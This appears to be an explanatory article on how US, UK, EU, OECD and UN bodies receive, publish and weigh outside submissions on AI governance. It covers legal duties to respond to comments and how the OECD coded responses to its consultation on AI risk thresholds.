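# How international and national bodies assess outside proposals for AI governance

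## What is an AI governance submission, and who receives it?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, guidelines and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The public bodies that write these laws, standards and guidelines usually ask companies, researchers and campaign groups for facts and opinions. A submission is a document that someone outside a public body sends to it, whether or not the body asked for one.

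In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, asked the public how to secure AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own instead of only answering questions. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew more than 80 substantive replies, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Amazon, Microsoft and Google replied, as did trade associations and university researchers. Piller (2026), who runs a company named Experiential AGI, filed *Response to NIST Request for Information* on the last day. It offered a framework built on "relational architecture", which treats the relationship between human and machine as the basic unit of agent security. Piller's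 comment and Amazon's are in the same docket, the public file where a US agency collects documents and comments on a matter.

### Invited or not, asking or not

Submissions fall into four kinds, depending on whether the receiving body invited them and whether they request action from it.

Many filings in the agent-security docket were invited and made requests. The most common request, according to the Technology Policy Institute, was for NIST to extend its existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft and several others wanted NIST to write supplements on agents for documents such as its AI Risk Management Framework rather than start a parallel scheme. A filing can also request restraint, as when the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without doing much for privacy or security.

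Other invited texts mainly inform. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* presents comments from two coalitions that set out to tell NIST how companies use agents in security work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did something similar when the UN sought views for its 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The OECD filled its answers with accounts of its own definitions and databases, among them a collection of more than 2,200 AI policy initiatives. It also urged the UN to avoid duplicating existing efforts, so even this text is not purely informational. (The OECD appears here as a sender. It is more often a recipient.)

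The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* is a fair example of an unsolicited request. The memo urges the US Department of Commerce to sponsor a new federally funded research centre for AI, and it appears not to be responding to a call for submissions. It is a borderline submission because the think tank published it on its own website and did not necessarily send it to anyone.

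Unsolicited texts that only inform are hard for outsiders to document. For example, a small firm might email the OECD its method for grading AI incidents, marked "for your information". The email would not appear in a public docket, and because the firm requested nothing, the OECD would not have to make a decision that showed whether anybody had opened it.

Submissions often combine information with proposals, partly because the bodies request both. In its *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds*, the OECD sought views on the levels of computing power or capability at which an AI system should trigger extra precautions. It asked which publications people had found useful, but also what requirements should apply to systems above a threshold, which nobody can answer without proposing something. NIST likewise encouraged case studies and "actionable recommendations" in the same sentence.

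### Five ways in

A call for input is a public invitation to send views, usually on set questions and by a deadline, before the body has drafted anything. In the US it is called a request for information, or RFI. NIST's RFI was open for two months, took comments only through the federal web portal, and listed nine questions that respondents short of time should answer first. *NIST RFI Response*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, follows NIST's numbering and prioritizes the same nine questions. The OECD's thresholds consultation was looser, with six questions, a deadline of 10 September 2024, and a page where participants could discuss one another's answers.

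A draft for comment comes later than a request for information (RFI), once there is a text to criticise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced one such draft on 24 November, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using it. People who comment on a draft can suggest new wording for a specific sentence, then check it against the final version. A response to an RFI may shape the whole document, but its influence is much harder to show.

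Companies submit descriptions of themselves to public registers. The main register in this field grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies report on how they follow the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the reports. The register opened in February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026, the OECD launched a shorter version to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026).

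Bodies fill expert groups by choosing people rather than texts. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an initiative of 46 countries and the European Union that works through the OECD, has an expert community of more than 500 specialists. They sit in groups on subjects such as AI incidents or computing power, and the groups contribute to particular reports. The UN filled its scientific panel on AI through an open call. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, the Secretary-General recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed the members. Experts in such groups can comment on a report before its scope is settled, an opportunity outside commenters cannot count on.

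The remaining form is the ordinary letter, email or policy memo, which has no set questions, no deadline and usually no public file. Some bodies keep permanent channels open for particular purposes. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three that the European Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for firms that build on another company's model, and one for whistleblowers. All three take allegations that somebody has broken the rules, so a proposal for better rules fits none of them.

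### Who reads and who decides

At the OECD, the secretariat, its permanent staff, writes drafts, and member governments make the decisions. For example, the OECD reports that at a ministerial meeting on the Global Partnership, the secretariat presented its work and ministers said what they wanted next, including further analysis of AI agents and wider use of the Hiroshima register. The OECD also says that groups representing business, organised labour, technologists and civil society join governments at its meetings on AI. A letter to the secretariat reaches the people who write the drafts, but they cannot adopt anything on their own.

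The UN divides the work among states, experts and chairs. The scientific panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one summary report a year, which the UN General Assembly requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may set out the evidence on licensing AI developers, for example, but they may not tell governments to license them, so the panel cannot grant a proposal's request to endorse a policy. The Global Dialogue is where states and other participants discuss AI governance. Its two co-chairs, both ambassadors, write a summary on their own responsibility. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, points out that this summary carries less political weight because states do not negotiate it. The next session, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, may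 produce something with more weight. Its co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account when they consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, but the decision remains with governments.

AI safety institutes are national bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and write guidance, most of it non-binding. The US institute has been renamed, and its official page now lists it as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It appears in earlier documents, including the RFI on agents, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Companies don't have to follow its advice, but NIST advice tends to end up in contracts and other agencies' rules.

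It is unclear who makes decisions at the US centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise its findings. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a claim by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the draft on uplift came out two weeks after its story. Anyone who comments on that draft cannot be sure who will make the final decision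 on it.

Unlike the other bodies, the European Commission's AI Office is a regulator. It oversees the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The Commission, which the office is part of, can examine a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office's staff is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

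The term "request for information" (RFI) causes confusion because it means different things in the United States and the EU. An American RFI is an open invitation that anybody can answer or ignore. The EU's AI Office sends requests for information as part of enforcing the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal ones, which went to companies that make general-purpose models, to 24 August 2026.

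### Three meanings of "evaluation"

People who send proposals to these bodies often want to know whether anyone will evaluate them. In AI policy, "evaluate" usually means testing a model, and CAISI uses it that way. For a submission, it can mean checking that the text is complete, summarising it together with others, or judging its merit. These take very different amounts of work, and a body can do either of the first two without judging the submission's merit.

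Completeness takes the least work to check. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat verifies three things before adding a company's report to the register: that the company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that the links work. The secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Companies vouch for the accuracy of their own reports. The OECD then displays their names and logos, while stating that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove a company whose report turns out to be false, but the rules don't specify who would detect this. NIST's RFI similarly required comments to arrive through the portal, on time and on topic, and NIST would then post them unchanged. Piller's comment has a tracking number, which shows that NIST received it but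 not what NIST thought of it.

Summarising takes more effort, since someone has to read every submission and report what it contains. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the agent-security docket in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. They reported that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that concern about these threats slows adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. These findings describe commenters' views, and a view can be common in a docket because it is correct or because many of the firms that wrote in sell similar products.

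Judging merit means deciding whether a claim is true or a proposal is good. For example, two think tanks in the same docket, FAI and CSET, cited attacks that get past AI models' built-in defences more than 90% of the time. An official summarizing the docket only has to record that they said so. To judge the claim, the official would have to find the experiments, see which models and defences they covered, and perhaps run them again. The official would need to do this before saying whether NIST should recommend a safeguard outside the model, as several companies in the docket urged.

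Official notices usually don't specify which of these the body will provide. NIST committed to "consider all relevant comments" and added that responses "may inform" its work. Someone must at least read a comment to judge whether it is relevant, but the notice does not commit NIST to checking the comment's claims or telling the sender what it concluded.

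## What must an institution do with comments it has invited?

When NIST asked for comments on agent security, it promised to consider them but did not promise to answer them. A US agency that proposes a binding rule must also answer the important comments, and a court can block the rule if the agency doesn't. Commenters' rights therefore depend heavily on what the body is drafting, even when the invitations look similar.

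Suppose a small research group writes two pages on testing advanced AI models. The group argues that developers often test an early version of a model and then keep training it, so the results may not hold for the version they release. It wants developers to repeat the tests on the final version. It sends the same two pages to a US agency proposing a rule, a US agency gathering information, a UK department, the European Commission and the UN.

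### A proposed US rule

The group is in the strongest position if a US agency has proposed a binding rule on how developers must test their models. Federal agencies make most such rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the agency to publish a notice describing the proposed rule or the issues involved. It must then let "interested persons" send data, views or arguments. After considering what they sent, it must publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose.

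The section doesn't mention replying to comments. The duty to reply comes from the courts. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments" that arrive during the comment period. The agency can answer everyone who raised the same point at once, in the text that accompanies the final rule or in a separate document, so it does not have to write to the research group.

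The U.S. Supreme Court's air pollution case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows what can happen when an agency leaves a comment unanswered. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to reject 23 states' plans for limiting pollution that drifts across their borders and to impose a single federal plan instead. It chose the pollution controls by estimating the point at which further spending would improve air quality only slightly, assuming that all the states would take part. Commenters warned that this point might shift if some states dropped out.

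Courts later put 12 of the rejections on hold, so the EPA could not apply its plan in those states. Under the agency's final rule, the plan would continue in whichever states remained. The Supreme Court held that this provision sidestepped the commenters' concern and that the EPA had given "no reasoned response" to it. The Court suspended enforcement against the states and companies that had sued.

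The ruling was temporary, by five votes to four, and the EPA had acted under the Clean Air Act's own comment procedure. But the test the Court applied, whether the rule was "arbitrary" or "capricious", is also in the Administrative Procedure Act. A commentator on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, found the dissent more convincing but thought the justices fundamentally disagreed about whether the EPA had responded to comments.

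The objection mattered in that case because the EPA's choice of controls depended on the assumption the commenters questioned. The research group's two pages would matter for a similar reason if an agency had justified its testing rule with results from early versions of models. The agency could still reject the group's proposal, perhaps because a second round of tests would cost too much for what it added, but it would have to give its reasons. If the rule concerned only how long developers must keep their test records, the agency could probably leave the comment unanswered.

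A comment also needs to be specific if lawyers want to use it in court later. The Clean Air Act requires objectors to have raised their point with "reasonable specificity", though the Court said they need not have made the identical argument to the agency. A comment calling for "more rigorous testing" would be much less useful to a court than one explaining which test results might not apply to the released model, and why.

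Under the E-Government Act of 2002, agencies must also put comments on proposed rules online as far as practicable, so the group's two-page comment would normally appear in the public docket.

### US guidance and requests for information

Much of what the US government writes about AI falls outside these duties. Section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", unless another statute requires notice or a hearing. It also doesn't cover military and foreign affairs or matters relating to grants or contracts. The contracts exception matters for AI because the government can influence developers through the conditions it sets as a customer. Other statutes may require it to take comments on those conditions.

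The *Perez* case concerned an interpretative rule, which is an agency's explanation of how it reads existing law. The Department of Labor had written in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It reversed that position in 2006, then restored it in 2010 without inviting comments. A trade association argued that a reversal this large amounted to amending the regulation, so the department should have consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Act's exemption from consultation covers all interpretative rules, including reversals, and that courts cannot make agencies follow more procedure than the Act requires. The tradeoff is that interpretative rules do not have the force of law.

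Voluntary technical guidance, which is most of what the US centre for testing AI produces, does not have the force of law either. Section 553 does not require the centre to invite comments on this guidance or to answer them. The centre may still do both, as a matter of policy or because it wants the help.

The duty to respond does not apply to an RFI because there is no proposed rule yet. Commenters on agent security had only NIST's promise to consider what they sent, and NIST warned that it might not consider late comments. If the research group had sent its two pages and NIST had ignored them, there would probably have been no duty for a court to enforce.

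The group could still send the comment again if an agency later proposed a binding rule on the same subject. This would be worth the small effort because the duty to respond covers comments received during the rule's own comment period, and the agency might not remember an earlier reply to an RFI.

### The UK: fair consultation, if there is a proposal

English courts judge consultations by four principles named after *Gunning*, a 1985 case about a London council's plans to close and merge schools. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, and give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently. It must allow them adequate time, then take their responses into account "conscientiously" when it decides.

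The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut the money it gave councils for council tax relief, and Haringey proposed to cover the gap by reducing relief for working-age claimants. Its consultation document did not mention the alternatives, such as raising council tax, spending less on services or using the council's reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned any alternative. The court declared the consultation unlawful because the council should have told residents, at least briefly, what the alternatives were and why it had rejected them.

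The *Gunning* principles require more of a body at the start of a consultation than the American rule does, and less at the end. A UK department has to explain its proposal well enough for the research group to criticise it, and sometimes has to describe options it has already discarded, but none of the four principles requires it to reply.

A court ruling that a consultation was unlawful can embarrass a public body, but it does not necessarily reopen the decision. The UK Supreme Court, for example, declined to make Haringey consult again because it thought that would be disproportionate.

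The principles also do not cover every public decision or every request for views. English common law has no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, but sometimes from a promise, an established practice or the unfairness of deciding without hearing the people affected. Even when a public body asks for views, a court may decide that it was only gathering information rather than consulting.

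The Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) concerned a survey of disabled people that the government ran while preparing a national disability strategy. About 14,000 people responded. The survey had 113 questions, mostly multiple choice, with only four boxes for comments, and it did not describe what the strategy might contain. A High Court judge had ruled that the survey was a consultation, that respondents had received too little information, and that the strategy was therefore unlawful.

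The Court of Appeal overturned that decision. It held that the *Gunning* principles apply only when a public body is proposing a specific decision that is likely to affect a person or a defined group directly. The proposal must be open enough for responses to influence it, but firm enough for the body to explain what it may decide and why. The disability strategy didn't exist when the survey went out, so the government had no proposal to explain. The government had called the survey part of its "ongoing consultation" and listed it on a website named Consultation Hub, but the court gave these labels no legal weight.

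For the same reason, the principles probably wouldn't cover an open question from a UK department, such as how it should approach testing advanced models, but they probably would cover a formal consultation on a proposal to make named companies repeat their tests before release. Awkwardly, a department therefore has the fewest legal duties when it asks early, which may be when outsiders can influence it most. The court would answer that officials cannot explain a plan they haven't made. Lord Justice Bean, one of the three judges, added that applying the principles to a general survey would be an "unwarranted judicialisation of public life".

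The *Eveleigh* judges also did not decide whether the principles bind a body that consults by choice. Courts have assumed that they do since *Coughlan* in 1999, when the judges said that anyone who consults must do so properly. But according to the Court of Appeal, nobody had argued the point fully in that case or since. Lord Justice Bean found it "far from obvious" that voluntary and compulsory consultations should follow the same rules. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, who gave the main judgment, found it hard to see why the principles, or something equivalent, should not apply once a public body had chosen to consult on a suitable decision.

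The Court of Appeal's *Liberty -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) narrowed the principles further. The Home Office had discussed new restrictions on protests with policing bodies but not with protest groups. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Another twist in the consultation case law*, by a law firm that represented an intervener supporting the challenge, explains that the conditions in *Eveleigh* turned out to be necessary but not sufficient. Courts must also look at the purpose and character of the exercise. The judges saw the meetings as routine contact between public authorities, which meant that the Home Office had no duty to hear the other side. (The restrictions were unlawful anyway, because ministers had gone beyond the power that Parliament gave them.)

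It is less clear how a court would treat private meetings between ministers and AI developers about a planned testing rule. AI companies, unlike the police, are not public bodies with responsibilities in the field. But a researcher who complained that ministers had heard only from the companies would first have to show that the meetings amounted to a consultation.

Courts still strike down flawed consultations. In January 2025 the High Court found that the government had consulted unlawfully on changes to the Work Capability Assessment, which it uses to decide on benefits for people too ill or disabled to work. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reports that the judge faulted how the government explained its proposals and how long it allowed for responses, which was less than eight weeks.

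A written policy of consulting may give outsiders less protection than they expect. In the High Court case *George Martin & Ors v The Chancellor of the Exchequer & Anor* (2026), farmers challenged the government for consulting only on how a new cap on inheritance tax relief would apply to property held in trusts, and not on the cap itself. They relied on three policy papers. In one of these, the government promised at least one formal public consultation in areas of significant reform, but only "where possible", and said it would generally not consult on straightforward changes to rates and allowances.

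The court refused permission for the case to go ahead. It found that the farmers had never had a legitimate expectation, meaning one that the law would protect, of the consultation they wanted. It also found that the subject was unsuitable for a court to rule on and that the claim was too late. The farmers had filed it three months after the consultation opened, but almost seven months after the Chancellor announced the cap.

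The UK government's general guidance for departments, *Consultation Principles 2018*, comes closer to promising an answer. Departments should take responses into account and should not ask about matters on which they already have a final view. They should publish a response within 12 weeks or explain why they can't. This response should state how many replies they received and how those replies informed the policy. The research group could therefore expect a published account of the consultation, though it might not mention the group's own two-page submission. The document states that it does not have legal force, so a missed deadline would not by itself give the group a legal case.

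### The EU: a duty to consult, with standards that do not bind

The Treaty on European Union requires the European Commission to carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned". The Commission set out the details in minimum standards adopted in 2002 and in its later Better Regulation guidelines. Under the 2002 standards, the Commission should make clear what it is consulting on, allow enough time to respond, acknowledge contributions and publish the results of open consultations online. When it proposes a law, it should also explain in the accompanying memorandum what it heard and how it took this into account.

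The research group could expect the Commission to publish its two pages and include them in a summary of all the comments, but it could not insist on a reply to its argument about early versions of models. The Commission made the 2002 standards non-binding because it did not want people to challenge its proposals in court over an alleged failure to consult. The group could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions.

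### The OECD and the UN

In its *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012), the OECD asks member governments to give the public meaningful opportunities to contribute to draft regulations and to the analysis behind them. It also asks them to publish the reasons for their regulatory decisions and, as far as possible, the relevant data. Governments should accept submissions from abroad too, which would help research groups that want to comment on another country's rules.

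The Recommendation goes further than US law on guidance. It says that regulatory agencies should have to engage with stakeholders when they write "guidelines and other forms of soft law", meaning official texts that influence behaviour without binding anyone. The United States is an OECD member, but section 553 exempts interpretative rules and policy statements from its comment procedure. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and compliance is uneven. A 2019 review for the OECD found that the vast majority of participating countries could make far more active use of the Recommendation.

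The Recommendation advises governments and does not set rules for the OECD's own secretariat. The closest provision is that supranational bodies with rule-making powers "should be encouraged" to apply the relevant parts. Whether the OECD is such a body is debatable, since its work on AI consists mostly of reports and non-binding standards. The OECD does consult in practice, and in 2011 it held a broad public consultation on the draft of this Recommendation and took input from academics and from its business and trade union advisory bodies.

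The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue must take stakeholders' contributions into account. This duty is firmer than NIST's promise in one respect, because it comes from the states that set up the process rather than the officials running it. But it could mean reading the research group's two pages closely, or reading a short summary of several hundred submissions.

A commenter could not ask a national court to decide which of these the co-chairs must do. The UN is immune from legal proceedings unless it waives its immunity, and the OECD has similar protection under agreements with its members. Commenters can complain to either organisation's staff or to a friendly government, and they can publicly press the organisation to keep any promises it made in its call for input.

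### The same comment on five routes

The table shows what happens to the research group's two pages on each route. The UK row assumes a formal consultation on a specific proposal, and the UN row assumes a call linked to the Global Dialogue.

| Route | Must the body consider it? | Must it publish it? | Must it answer? | Can a court enforce this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule | Yes | Yes, online as far as practicable | Yes, if the point is significant; one answer can cover many comments | Yes; it can suspend or overturn the rule |
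| US request for information (NIST's on agent security) | NIST promised to, if the comment was relevant and on time | NIST promised to post it unchanged | No | Probably not |
| UK consultation | Yes, conscientiously | Guidance asks for an account of the responses, not each full text | Guidance asks for one public response to everyone within 12 weeks | Yes for fair consideration; not for the guidance alone |
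| EU consultation | Yes, under the Commission's own standards | Yes, under the same standards | Collectively, in a summary and in the memorandum with any proposed law | Generally not; the Ombudsman can investigate |
| UN call for input | The co-chairs must take contributions into account | Depends on the call | Depends on the call | No, unless the UN waives its immunity |

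## How does the OECD turn outside comments into reports and standards?

No court can make the OECD read outside comments, so their influence depends on the organisation's own working practices, which differ for reports and standards. The secretariat and its experts can publish a report on AI without committing any government to its conclusions, but a standard such as the OECD's AI principles needs the agreement of member governments. The OECD has asked the public to comment on some of its AI reports. It wrote the AI principles with a group of experts and later revised them based mainly on what governments told it.

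### From expert group to Council

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations on national policy. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and the G20 group of large economies based its own AI principles on it a month later.

The work began in May 2018, when the OECD's digital policy committee, made up of government delegates, decided to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, technical bodies and civil society joined. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and produced a document on what the principles should cover.

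The committee of government delegates then drafted a Recommendation based on the experts' document and consulted other OECD bodies about it. The committee approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. The final decision belonged to the Council, the OECD's governing body, in which every member country has a seat. The Council adopted the Recommendation at a meeting of ministers that opened on 22 May.

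The committee approved its draft within weeks of the experts' last meeting. Outsiders with an idea for the principles therefore had their best chance before February 2019, while the experts were still deciding what to cover. After that, outsiders probably needed a government delegate to raise the idea for them.

In an annual update on its standards, the OECD (2024) described a "bottom-up" approach in which specialist committees develop the texts and the Council provides political oversight. Governments adopt standards by consensus, which makes it hard to include specific demands. Delegates might all accept that AI systems should be safe throughout their lifecycle, as the Recommendation says. But each could find a reason to object to a requirement for a particular test at a particular time, such as a research group's proposal that developers repeat their safety tests on the final version of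 a model.

The OECD's *In-depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2023) presented the drafting of the AI Recommendation as good practice for other committees. The OECD was judging its own work, and its praise concerned the range of people who took part. The evaluation's summary does not include what any of the experts asked for or whether they got it.

### The 2024 revision

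The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In 2023 it updated the definition of an "AI system", partly to clarify that the text covers systems that generate content. The committee and its working party on AI governance approved the new definition on 16 October, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

The second revision, on 3 May 2024, went further. Its additions included text on misinformation and deliberate misuse, and a call for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves badly. In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) said that for these changes the secretariat drew on two earlier reviews and on the AI policies that officials in 70 jurisdictions report to the OECD twice a year. In December 2023 the secretariat also asked the working party's government delegates, in a questionnaire, what had been difficult about applying the principles and whether the principles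 were still relevant.

Some questions drew few answers. The report says that most of the 46 countries that had signed up to the Recommendation saw disinformation and cybersecurity threats as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart behind that statement combines answers from only seven respondents. Seventeen answered the matching question on opportunities. Governments also raised disinformation elsewhere in the questionnaire, so the new text on it was not based on those seven answers alone.

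None of this appears to have involved the general public. The report's account of its methods, the history published with the Recommendation, and *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article about the update, don't mention an open call for comments. Outsiders may still have influenced the revision through the experts who advise the working party, or through the business, union and civil society groups that attend its meetings. But people without such a connection had no set questions to answer or deadline for sending comments.

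### Permanent seats for business, unions and civil society

Business and organised labour have had official status at the OECD since 1962. Business at OECD, still widely known by its old initials BIAC, represents employers, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions. According to the OECD, the Secretary-General and the Council consult both every year, and most committees deal with them regularly. Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee* page lists the working party on AI governance among the bodies it works with.

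Civil society groups waited much longer, campaigning for equal status for more than a decade before the Secretary-General backed formal participation in 2008, according to the digital rights group EFF. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents them in the OECD's digital policy work. It accepts participants who endorse its founding declaration and show a commitment to the public interest, as long as they don't represent a business, technical organisation or government. Technical organisations have their own committee, ITAC.

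How outsiders can contribute depends on who they are. A digital rights campaigner could join CSISAC, while a small AI company would have to persuade a business federation to take up its idea. The OECD's evaluation found BIAC, TUAC and CSISAC all satisfied with their part in the digital committee's work between 2009 and 2020, but did not report whether people without a seat were satisfied. It also advised the committee to review periodically which civil society organisations took part and to keep a balance among the interests they represented.

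Individual specialists can also take part through the expert groups. The OECD turned its one-off group of 2018 into a permanent network in 2020. By early 2024 the network had more than 400 members in six groups, which met every month or two. It has since become the expert community of the Global Partnership on AI. A group member may have six or more chances a year to comment on work in progress, while a public consultation offers only one.

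Still, taking part does not guarantee influence over the result. In 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which advises companies on how to find and deal with harm their AI might cause. An expert group of more than 100 people did the preparatory work, and two committees oversaw the project. BIAC, TUAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch, a civil society network, reviewed the text and gave feedback.

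Two of the four were unhappy with the outcome. In TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the unions said they had supported the project from the start and had expected concrete actions on risks to workers, with examples. The published guidance takes what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach", which sets out a general procedure without covering particular harms. The unions also complained that it does not mention collective bargaining. OECD Watch had lobbied for stronger text for two years, and its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticised the same lack of specific harms. The network still found the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's six steps for responsible business to AI and stresses involving the people whom AI affects.

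Outsiders cannot tell who asked for what, or why the unions' request failed, because the OECD thanks the four groups for their feedback without describing it. Business at OECD may have influenced the result, since it had the same opportunity to comment and companies often prefer general guidance. Governments might also have wanted a general text for their own reasons, such as differences between their laws.

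The unions and campaigners may get another chance to comment. Australia's contact point for responsible business (AusNCP) reported in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that the OECD was developing an online tool to go with the guidance and would update it through consultation. OECD Watch plans to press for examples that deal with the most serious risks.

### The consultation on risk thresholds

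The OECD's 2024 consultation on when AI systems should face extra precautions left a much fuller record of what outsiders said. Governments had begun to set thresholds for these precautions by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Some critics thought these figures were arbitrary.

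The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked six open questions, which in shortened form were:

1. Which publications or other resources on thresholds have you found useful?
2. How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power?
3. Which other types of threshold would be valuable?
4. How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure real systems against them?
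5. What requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold?
6. What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind?

The secretariat issued the call on behalf of the three co-chairs of an expert group on the future of AI. The call carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries. No draft standard was under consideration, and the OECD promised only that the results would "inform further research, analysis, and products".

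*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the consultation. Three of the six authors worked for the OECD's AI team and the others for research centres in Britain. The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, including a three-week extension. To answer, people had to log in with an account from a company such as Google or Microsoft, or sign up to a commenting service.

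The stated number of participants is 45, but the appendix lists 47 entries, two of them anonymous. Anyone could take part, and one person used the name "Herp Derpingson", but many participants were already specialists. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the expert group behind the call. Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who wrote or co-wrote two of the three papers that participants recommended most often, also sent in comments. Schuett had co-written the third.

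Alongside the consultation, the team surveyed experts. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's own network and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. The team asked each participant to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey made it easy to compare opinions on the same statement, while the consultation was meant to catch opinions that the people who wrote the statements had not thought of.

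### How two analysts sorted the comments

Free text is hard to compare because two people can make the same point in different words. The team therefore coded the comments, sorting them under a fixed list of labels so that they could be counted.

Two policy analysts first read the comments together and drew up a list of topics, such as the benefits of compute thresholds and how governments might set thresholds. Each analyst then labelled the comments alone. A comment could have several labels under most topics, but only one on whether compute thresholds and other thresholds complement each other. The analysts met again to merge labels with nearly the same meaning and agree on a final list. Finally, they checked how far their labelling matched and settled the remaining differences.

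One participant, for example, called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, and argued that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer must take. An analyst could reasonably have given this comment two labels, one for the view that compute is an imperfect measure of risk (expressed by 25 participants) and one for the view that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold (expressed by 26).

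Having two people label the comments separately guards against one person's misreadings, but less so against assumptions they share. The authors acknowledge that some subjectivity may remain. They do not report how often the two analysts disagreed before settling their differences.

Three analysts reviewed the consultation responses and the written survey answers together for a further analysis. They kept a response under a theme only if at least two of them thought it relevant. This saved time on a large amount of text, but it risked leaving out unusual comments, whose relevance may be obvious to only one reader.

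### What the participants thought

The consultation and the survey gave similar pictures where they covered the same ground.

| View | Participants in the consultation who expressed it | Average agreement with a similar survey statement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone | 26 | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should depend on a model's capabilities and the safeguards around them | 19 | 1.13 |
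| Some should depend on where and by whom a system is used | 14 | 0.94 |
| Some should depend on the probability and severity of harm | 13 | 1.07 |

Few participants took an extreme position on compute thresholds. Three thought they were sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using them. Supporters liked that developers can calculate compute before a model exists, which allows regulators to act early. The most common worry after imprecision, raised by 14 participants, was that a fixed number would quickly go out of date as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

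In the survey, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), though they did not want governments to do it alone either (−0.42).

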